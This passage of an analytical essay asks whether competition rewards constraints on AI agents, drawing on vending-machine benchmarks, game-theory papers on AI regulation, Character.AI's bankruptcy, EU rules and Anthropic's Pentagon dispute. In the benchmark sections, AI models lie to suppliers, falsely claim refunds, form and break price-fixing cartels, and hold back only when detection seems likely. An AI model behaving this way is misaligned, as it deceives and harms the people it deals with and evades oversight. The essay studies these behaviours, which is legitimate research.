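The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or complain. That should make deception look more profitable than it would be in a real shop, so its small contribution is more surprising. However, a sales pitch offers fewer chances to profit from lying than a year of running a business.

### Vending machines without rivals

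The solo version of Vending-Bench 2 has no competing machines, so an agent can deceive suppliers and customers but can't fix prices with competitors. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Claude Opus 4.6 raised the solo record to $8,018 from Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. Claude World, an unofficial site about the Claude models, reports that the model told one supplier it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying from their competitors, and got a 40% discount as a result.

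Individual deals like this are the best evidence in the benchmark that lying is profitable, because the discount followed directly from the lie. They don't show what an equally skilled honest negotiator would have got from the same supplier, or what happens to a liar whose suppliers talk to each other.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and made much less money than they did. This is weak evidence that honesty reduces profit, because most of the model's failures had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also left its vending machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

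Honesty might explain only one of Opus 4.8's failures, its weak bargaining. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot less because it filled its working memory more slowly. If a setting unrelated to honesty can change the result that much, the difference between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is weak evidence of how much a constraint hurts performance.

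Comparing more models doesn't solve the problem:

| Model | Average solo balance | Did Andon Labs find it lying to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |

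The two models that did not lie to suppliers averaged $12,567, and the six others averaged $10,723. The order reverses without Astra, a very capable model, so the difference is evidence about Astra rather than about the effect of lying.

Opus 5.5 did not fix prices when competing with rivals, as Opus 5 had. Its balance when running alone was also almost $2,000 lower than Opus 5's, but the new restraint can't explain that difference, because a model running alone has no rivals to collude with.

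### Vending machines side by side

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They are told the others are AI models but see only human pseudonyms. Balances from different rounds are hard to compare because the rivals change.

| Round in 2026 | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds; GPT-5.5 did neither |
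| May | Claude Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 started every cartel; Opus 4.8 joined some; GPT-5.5 joined none |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one |
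| September | GPT-6 Sol won with about $10,500; Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made about $8,000 each | Nobody colluded; all three lied to suppliers |

Before these rounds, Opus 4.6 had recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the April result to a wide audience in a post relayed by Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has a stake in the comparison, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

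The June round is the most direct challenge to Hendrycks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to fix prices in five games and still finished ahead of the model that sent them. Refusing may even have helped, since customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine and an agent outside a cartel can take sales from its members by undercutting them. If GPT-5.5 did this, its constraint against collusion increased its profits because its rivals were colluding. Andon Labs doesn't break the balances down finely enough to confirm it.

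An unconstrained agent can do better still by joining the cartel and then undercutting it. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in July. All three models were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then set its own price at $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. If all three had charged $2.15 and split sales evenly, each would have made about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. Sol could instead make 64 cents on every bottle until the others responded.

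Opus 5 soon retaliated by cutting its own price to $2.14, which ended the advantage. Sol then reported Opus 5 to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management acknowledged reports but never acted on them, so an agent in the Arena risks retaliation from rivals but no penalty from a regulator.

The July balances reported by TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, put Sol only about $400 ahead. Sol's win doesn't show that honesty pays, because the round compared two unconstrained agents. Sol broke two agreements, though Opus 5 broke far more. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also helps customers, so the number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm.

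July's refunds come closer to showing how much one constraint costs an agent. TechRepublic reported that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 over six games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 and reasoned in one game that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. If the two received similar numbers of requests, Sol gave up about $108 more per game, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. Differences in skill can easily mask a disadvantage that small, but it could still matter in a market where the most profitable agents are copied for long enough.

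In all five rounds, an OpenAI model beat the newest Claude model in the game, although the OpenAI models' conduct ranged from refusing every cartel to inventing supplier quotes. Which company developed a model was therefore a better predictor of the result than how constrained the model was.

The models' restraint was also less reliable than the table suggests. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually reasoned that it might be punished, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics. An agent that avoids collusion only when it expects a penalty should not count as constrained. Fable 5 would lie and fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. That would match Ely and Szentes's model, in which the misconduct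 that survives is the kind that monitoring misses. Fable 5 also justified some of its behaviour by saying that the customers were simulated, so it might act differently in a real business.

### Isolating the constraint

A better experiment would run the same model with and without the constraint. Changing the instructions would be easiest, but a model told to be honest may also become timid in negotiations, and retraining it may alter its skill. Filtering its messages would better isolate the effect of the constraint. Software could compare each outgoing email with the figures in the model's records and send back any that contained a lie. It would also send back a similar number of the unconstrained version's honest emails, so that both versions spent the same effort on rewriting.

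Both versions would then play against the same rivals, with the same suppliers and customer demand. The experimenters would also vary the penalties. In some games nobody would check anything, as in the present Arena. In others, suppliers would discover a set fraction of lies and stop dealing with the liar, customers refused a refund would shop elsewhere, and management would fine cartels. The difference in profit between the versions would show how much the constraint costs at each level of enforcement, and at what level lying stops being profitable. Repeating the games with more unconstrained rivals would show whether that cost depends on how common they are.

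The experiment would need far more games than the four to six in Andon Labs' recent Arena rounds. If final balances vary by about $2,000 from one run to the next, which is only a guess, reliably detecting a $500 difference would take about 250 runs of each version. At GPT-6 Sol's solo fee of $104 per run, testing both versions would cost about $52,000. To measure selection as well as profit, the experimenters would also have to let each version's earnings determine how many copies of it run in the next round.

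Realistic penalties are hard to simulate, and real businesses do not yet provide enough data to replace simulations. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models start companies and compete for profit in the real world. The ventures it displays most prominently, including a funeral-programme service and a translation service, had made at most four sales each, and all were losing money.

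## Whether firms gain from constraining their agents

If a group is all the agents one firm runs, selection between groups depends on how much business the firm gains or loses as more of its agents become constrained.

### Who has to notice, and who has to lose

Customers, courts, insurers and employees can all make it profitable for a firm to constrain its agents, but only if they can observe something about those agents. Whether the firm gains also depends on who bears the loss when an agent misbehaves.

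| Source of the gain | What somebody must observe | Whose loss matters |
|---|---|---|
| Customers choosing a supplier | How the agent behaves, before they buy | Their own |
| Repeat business | How it behaved, before they buy again | Their own |
| Liability | The harm, and which agent caused it | Anyone's, if the victim can sue and the firm can pay |
| Insurance | How risky the agent is, before anything goes wrong | The insurer's, which it recovers through premiums |
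| Recruitment | How the firm's agents behave, from outside the firm | Other people's, if applicants care about it |

Firms that rent AI agents mostly protect themselves, not the people their agents deal with. A shop will stop renting a customer-service agent that gives away stock, but it may be content with one that wrongly refuses refunds, since shoppers bear that loss. If the shop is content, the agent's developer gains nothing by constraining it. The shop gains from constraining the agent only if shoppers would otherwise notice the wrongful refusals and go elsewhere.

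Liability can protect people who never chose to use the agent, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $30 million runs agents with a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and a constraint costing $1 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The constraint would prevent $7.5 million of expected harm a year, but it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $450,000. That is less than the constraint costs, so the firm does better without it.

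An insurer that covered the full $500 million could correct this by charging a constrained firm up to $7.5 million less. But it would have to tell constrained firms from unconstrained ones before any disaster, or it would charge both the same premium. A firm would also have little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the cover protects other people. Insurance therefore works best if a law or a large client requires it.

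Constraining its agents could also help a firm indirectly, through recruitment. If skilled engineers prefer firms whose agents behave well, those firms may build better products or pay lower salaries. But engineers also like to join successful firms, so when a careful firm hires well, its care may not be the reason.

### A game of users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model what happens when customers cannot inspect an AI system and must rely on a regulator. Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator, each drawn at random from a separate population. The user chooses whether to adopt the system, the developer whether to build it safely at extra cost, and the regulator whether to pay to enforce safety rules. Within each population, individuals tend to copy those who earn more.

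With the values the researchers used for cheap regulation, the payoffs when the user adopts are:

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4 × ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4 × ε | 4 | 4 |

The factor ε is the fraction of the benefit that an unsafe system still provides, and it is negative if the system harms the user on balance. If the user does not adopt, nobody gains anything, and a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose 0.5.

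A regulator gets funding of 4 whenever users adopt, whether or not it enforces, so regulators that don't enforce always do better and others copy them. Without enforcement, an unsafe developer earns 4 and a safe one 3.5. Raising the fine makes no difference because nobody imposes it. Users end up adopting unsafe systems if ε is positive and nothing if it is negative.

Alalawi and colleagues first try to fix this by having governments reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and every user adopts. Regulators then gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, since otherwise there are too few to catch. Developers become safe once more than a third of regulators enforce. In some simulations the result is an endless cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing, and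 unsafe development returns.

Letting users judge the regulators works better. If regulators' records are public and users adopt AI systems only under a regulator that enforces the rules, a regulator that shirks gets a payoff of 0 instead of 4. Regulators do better by enforcing, even when every developer is already safe, as long as more than one in eight users is willing to adopt on these terms. If all regulators enforce, developers do better by building safely once more than a third of users are willing to adopt this way.

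This solution fails when enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator loses money even if everyone adopts. Caution can then leave users worse off, because they refuse low-risk systems that would have benefited them even without enforcement.

The game is a limited test of whether an individual firm gains from restraint, because users meet developers at random and cannot choose a safe one over an unsafe one. A safe developer therefore sells no more than its rivals and gains only by avoiding fines. Users' trust increases sales for the whole industry, including unsafe developers. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that future work let users choose between systems. If customers could compare developers, restraint would bring a firm more business than it does in this game.

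In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play users, developers and regulators, using GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. The models trusted and cooperated less than the theory predicts. Letting users judge regulators tended to make developers and regulators behave worse, although results differed between the two models. Because successful strategies did not multiply in these games, the results are evidence about how two older models play, not about selection.

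### Customers who choose how often to check

Repeat business gives customers another way to discipline a firm, because they can check its product and leave. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model a user who deals with the same developer for several rounds, where each check costs the user something. They define trust as checking less often. Users follow one of five strategies:

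- **Always adopt**, without checking.
- **Never adopt.**
- **Always check:** adopt in the first round, then continue only if the developer was safe in the previous one.
- **Learn to trust:** start by always checking, but after several safe rounds in a row check only occasionally.
- **Learn to distrust:** start by always checking, but after several unsafe rounds in a row stop adopting and check only occasionally.

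In the paper's main example, a developer earns 4 per round of adoption, safety costs it 0.5 per round, and the relationship with a user lasts ten rounds. The penalty for unsafe development can be as low as 0.1 per round. With that penalty, an unsafe developer averages 3.9 per round from users who never check, but only 0.39 from users who do, because they leave after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 from either. If everyone tries the product, safe development earns more once about 11% of users check, so the users who don't check also get a safe product.

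But users who check developers are contributing to a public good. When developers are safe, users who never check get the same product without the expense of checking, so others copy them. Once too few users check, unsafe development becomes profitable again. Users can reduce the expense of checking by learning to trust developers. A user who checks the first three rounds and a quarter of the rest makes fewer than half as many checks as one who always checks.

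Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Safe systems that users widely adopt | The penalty exceeds the cost of safety |
| Unsafe systems that users widely adopt | The penalty is below the cost of safety, and unsafe systems still benefit users |
| Unsafe systems that nobody adopts | Unsafe systems harm users |

If unsafe systems harm users, a large penalty does not guarantee safe, widely used systems, because users who have abandoned the market may not return. The burden of checking must also be low enough that users check at least occasionally. In simulations with a penalty of only 0.1, all developers became safe when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When the reduction was 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and adoption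 collapsed.

Safety lasted longer when users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others, apparently because a few users kept checking. In one version, users and developers tried a random strategy 10% of the time, and 56% of developers were still safe when each check lowered a user's payoff by 2.

The penalty in this model applies in every round where someone adopts an unsafe system. If a real authority caught only 5% of cases, each fine would have to exceed 10 to outweigh a safety cost of 0.5. A fine of 10 is two and a half times what the developer earns from the round, and a small firm may be unable to pay it.

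As in the earlier game, customers who leave an unsafe developer do not move to a safe one, so the model omits a large part of what a careful firm might gain. On the other hand, it assumes that a check always reveals the truth. A manager who sees a purchasing agent's invoices but not its emails could check every week and learn nothing about its honesty. The results of both models follow from payoffs that the researchers chose, not from market data.

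### Competition between firms and workers' trust

Human firms provide some actual data. Under cultural group selection, tougher competition between firms should spread cooperative norms, because firms whose employees work well together survive and others imitate them. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, tested this with four comparisons:

- people whose firms faced more competition and people whose firms faced less
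- people in US states before and after competition increased there, following the deregulation of banks
- workers who moved to more competitive industries
- participants in laboratory groups with and without a rival group

More competition went with more trust in all four. This agreement is the study's main strength, because each has different weaknesses. For example, trusting people might choose to work in competitive industries, but in the laboratory the experimenters decided who faced a rival.

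The laboratory groups played a public goods game. In the competitive version, members received their share of the pool only if their group contributed at least as much as another randomly chosen group. They contributed more in every round than members did without competition, and their contributions did not decline over time as they usually do in such games.

Self-interest could explain much of this. Suppose four players each contribute ten units to a pool that is doubled and split equally, so each gets back 20. In the ordinary game, a player who holds back one unit ends up with 20.5. But if a rival group has contributed 40, holding back that unit forfeits the payout and leaves the player with 1. Self-interest less easily explains why players who had faced a rival also said in a later survey that they trusted people more in general. Francois and colleagues think it implausible that such a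 short experiment has permanent effects, but suggest that years of similar competition at work might.

The comparisons show that competition between groups is followed by more trust. Selection among firms is one possible reason, but employees might also learn that they need each other when a rival threatens their jobs. None of the comparisons measures whether firms with more trusting employees grew faster, which the between-group term of the Price equation requires.

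The results apply only loosely to software agents. A software agent does not become more trusting when its employer faces a competitor, unless someone changes its instructions or replaces it. Managers may still choose more cooperative agents when competition makes internal conflict more damaging. But trust among colleagues differs from honesty towards outsiders, and a firm under pressure could want agents that are ruthless with suppliers even if they are scrupulous with one another.

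How a firm organises competition among its own agents may also matter. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game for money. Competing against members of their own group made people less trustworthy than competing against other groups or not competing at all. A firm that makes its purchasing agents compete for orders might see the same pattern, although the cause among agents would be selection rather than resentment.

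### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform. This looks like competition eliminating a firm whose agents lacked constraints.

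The accounts suggest the firm would have failed anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from a court declaration by the company's chief executive. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even without legal bills it would have lost more than $4 million a month.

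The company was losing $8–9 million a month by August. If its spending that month was typical, legal costs can explain at most about half of the loss, and probably less, because that half also includes rent, marketing and everything else. The company said in its filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

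The lawsuits may have harmed the company beyond its legal bills. Koebler points out that other AI companies also lose money but have kept raising more or can draw on advertising revenue. Investors may have been reluctant to rescue a company facing claims over children's deaths. The case also offers a little evidence on recruitment, since the company said many employees left because they doubted it would survive. Those doubts were about the firm's finances, although the lawsuits could have added to them.

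Customers stayed with companion apps. The apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), more than twelve times what they earned in the same quarter of 2023.

Character.AI's chatbots may also keep running after the company is gone. In October it warned that it would shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. In December it announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that it had found a buyer, which plans to keep the service running. The winning bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and the sale covers the models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney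 is to pay another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

The bankruptcy would remove a careless firm, but it might barely change the number of running agents, because the same chatbots would be talking to most of the same people under a new owner. The main difference so far is that the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. Forty state attorneys general have also asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to the sale. Bankruptcy reduces the number of unconstrained agents only if their new owner shuts them down or constrains them, or if other firms become more careful after seeing what happened.

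### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic promotes itself as a safety-focused developer and has grown very quickly, so a firm can market itself on safety and prosper. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that the company generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 and has $131 billion on hand.

They do not show that constraining agents caused the growth. Anthropic's best model is the most capable on the market, so many customers would presumably buy it whatever its principles. A company's reputation for safety is also an unreliable guide to how its agents behave. Several of Anthropic's Claude models lied to suppliers or fixed prices in the vending-machine tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did neither.

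Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is better evidence than advertising of how much the company expects restraint to hurt its business, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI.

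If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic seems to think that investors will accept inexpensive safety commitments but worry about expensive ones. This fits the view that a firm loses business if it adopts the most demanding restraints alone. But this is one commentator's interpretation, and it concerns how fast a developer builds new models, not whether its agents lie.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company writes at length about what could go wrong for shareholders but says little about risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so this emphasis is not evidence of bad faith. It does show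 the limit of relying on investors to reward restraint, since they have a financial reason to care about harm to the public only where it might reduce the value of their shares.

### What buyers choose

Public evidence on whether businesses pay for well-behaved agents is mostly indirect. Sellers such as OpenAI advertise their models' alignment, but Character.AI's decisions as a buyer suggest that businesses may not pay for it. Bot Mutiny reports that the company moved to cheaper computing and began adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. The company said it did this to cut spending, even though it was facing lawsuits over its chatbots' conduct. But a company running out of money is not a typical customer, and the change could have made its chatbots more or less safe.

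Direct evidence may be lacking partly because restraint can pay for itself through a rise in customer retention too small for most firms to notice. In July's vending-machine contest, GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds to customers cost it roughly 1.5% of its final balance compared with Claude Opus 5. Suppose a similar constraint reduced a firm's annual profit per customer by 1.5%, and that the firm normally keeps 80% of its customers from one year to the next, so that each stays five years on average. The constraint would break even if it raised retention to 80.3%. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 280,000 customers served by constrained agents and as many served by unconstrained ones.

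A survey of purchasing managers would need far fewer people. Researchers could ask them to choose between pairs of imaginary agents that differ in price, accuracy and audited conduct, then calculate how much more they would pay for the better-behaved one. The estimate would probably be too high, because respondents would not be spending real money. Contract renewals after a publicised incident would be stronger evidence, especially if the data separated buyers whom the agent had harmed from buyers who had profited from its misconduct. If only the harmed buyers left, firms would gain from preventing their agents from harming customers, but not from preventing harm to anyone else.

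## How states reward and punish constraints

Customers have little reason to punish a firm for harm its agents do to strangers, but a state can fine the firm, ban its product or let the victims sue. A state can therefore make a constraint profitable even if customers alone would not pay for it. But a state also competes with other states for military power, investment and technology, and it may want agents that give it an advantage. The group in that competition is all the agents that a country's firms and government run.

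A state that sets rules changes which agents succeed in its own market. If the expected fine exceeds what a firm gains by ignoring a constraint, constrained agents become more common, even if no other country is involved. Once every firm complies, the law keeps the constraint in place. If the government repeals the law, firms again have an incentive to drop the constraint.

The same government can want different things in its two roles, depending on whom a constraint protects:

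| The agent will not... | Who mainly benefits | The state as rule-setter | The state as rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defraud customers | Citizens | Rewards the constraint | Has little reason to object |
| Sabotage its operator's work | The operator | Rewards it | Rewards it strongly |
| Help to monitor citizens in bulk | Citizens | May reward it | May punish it, if security agencies want the information |
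| Fire a weapon without human approval | Civilians and soldiers, many of them abroad | Often exempts military use | May punish it, if rivals have no such limit |

### When strict rules spread, and when lax ones do

A strict rule in one large market can change products everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the city where the European Union (EU) makes many of its rules. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she gives five conditions for it:

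- The market is too large for firms to give up.
- Its regulators have the skill and power to enforce their rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than other places.
- Firms cannot escape the rules by moving.
- Firms cannot cheaply make a separate version for each market.

Apple's responses to two EU rules show how much the last condition matters. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed the port on new iPhones worldwide, because making two kinds of hardware is expensive. The EU also required Apple to allow rival app stores, but Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, because software can check where a user is.

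Lax rules tend to spread when a rule depends on where a firm is based instead of where it sells. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, so states have a reason to attract companies with lax company law. Critics call this the Delaware effect, after the state so many companies choose. David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), contrasted it with a California effect, in which that state's strict limits on car emissions spread elsewhere because carmakers wanted to sell in California. The EU's AI Act works like California's limits because it covers foreign developers that sell in the EU. A rule that depended on where a model was trained would be easier to escape.

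Even a firm that wants to keep selling in the strict market has to decide what to do elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in the strict market after complying with its rules, and $300 million in other countries. It will choose whichever option loses the least money:

| Situation | Loss from one strict version everywhere | Loss from running two versions | Loss from leaving the strict market | Choice |
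|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint cuts profit elsewhere by 5%; a second version is expensive | $15 million | $40 million | $100 million | Strict version everywhere |
| Constraint cuts profit elsewhere by 5%; a second version is cheap | $15 million | $1 million | $100 million | Two versions |
| Constraint cuts profit elsewhere by 40%; a second version is very expensive | $120 million | $150 million | $100 million | Leave |

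Only the first choice is a Brussels effect. Many constraints on AI agents probably belong in the second row, because a developer can change an agent's instructions or add a filter based on where the customer is. Constraints that come from training are more expensive to vary. A strict market also has less influence over open-weight models, such as the Chinese ones that American firms are adopting, because anyone who downloads a model can modify it.

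Other governments may also copy the rule. Firms that already comply with it abroad then have a reason to support it at home, because it would impose the same expense on rivals that sell only in the home market.

### What the EU postponed and what it banned

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

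The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said that the technical standards firms would need were not ready and that some member states had been slow to appoint regulators. These are failures to meet Bradford's second condition. The Commission also said the amendment would reduce burdens on European business. Earlier that year, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, arguing that complex rules put Europe's competitiveness at risk. Administrative delay and rivalry with laxer countries were therefore both reasons to postpone, and it is unclear from the decision alone which mattered more.

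The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and has applied since 2 December, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Parliament and member states added the ban to the Commission's original proposal after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on a large scale around the start of 2026.

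Different political pressures may explain why the EU could relax its duties on high-risk AI and tighten those on nudification in a single law. The high-risk duties fall on many European employers and manufacturers, who can argue that foreign rivals avoid them. Hardly any European industry depends on nudification, and a country gains no strategic advantage by allowing it. Its victims are also easy to identify, and many are voters.

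So far there is little evidence that either change has altered products worldwide. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so they have not forced any firm to change, although some may have prepared for them. The nudification ban is only days old. The main change to Grok came in January, when xAI's social network X said it had stopped all users worldwide from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It blocked the generation of such images only in places where they were illegal. X took both measures under pressure from several governments, including Britain's and California's, as well as the EU.

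General-purpose models are a better candidate for a Brussels effect. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for doing so, while Meta refused. A developer that tests a model for the European market has also tested the model it sells elsewhere. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had their own safety frameworks, so some of this testing would have happened anyway.

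The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where competition between states is most intense. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Anthropic's two limits

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, punished a developer in 2026 for limits it had accepted for two years. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. From 2025, Anthropic supplied dedicated models called Claude Gov, under terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive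 cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. If so, a promise to stay within the law would provide little protection against them.

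The department argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had wanted officials to call it for permission before making exceptions to its limits.

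Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Media reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

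On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government responded within days:

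- President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated to defence.
- The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

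In June a presidential memo went further, barring vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying without approval any model that the military depends on. This is also a demand for restraint, since vendors must give up control over their own product. The government wanted constraints that protect the operator but objected to ones that limit what the operator may do.

The two prohibitions were contract terms, not part of the model's own behaviour. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the limits technically. The dispute is therefore evidence of how a state treats a developer that imposes limits, but only indirect evidence of how it would treat an agent that refuses an order.

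### What the courts thought the government had punished

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

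The disagreement matters because the government's reason for punishing the company affects what selection will favour. If the company was punished for speaking out, a developer could keep the same limits and avoid punishment by negotiating quietly. But if it was punished for refusing the contract term, developers with such limits will lose defence work even if they negotiate quietly.

Judge Lin relied partly on the timing. Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public, and the penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government was also still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model Mythos, which would be odd if it feared sabotage. Judge Lin found it plausible that the department would have quietly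 made a deal after punishing the company in public.

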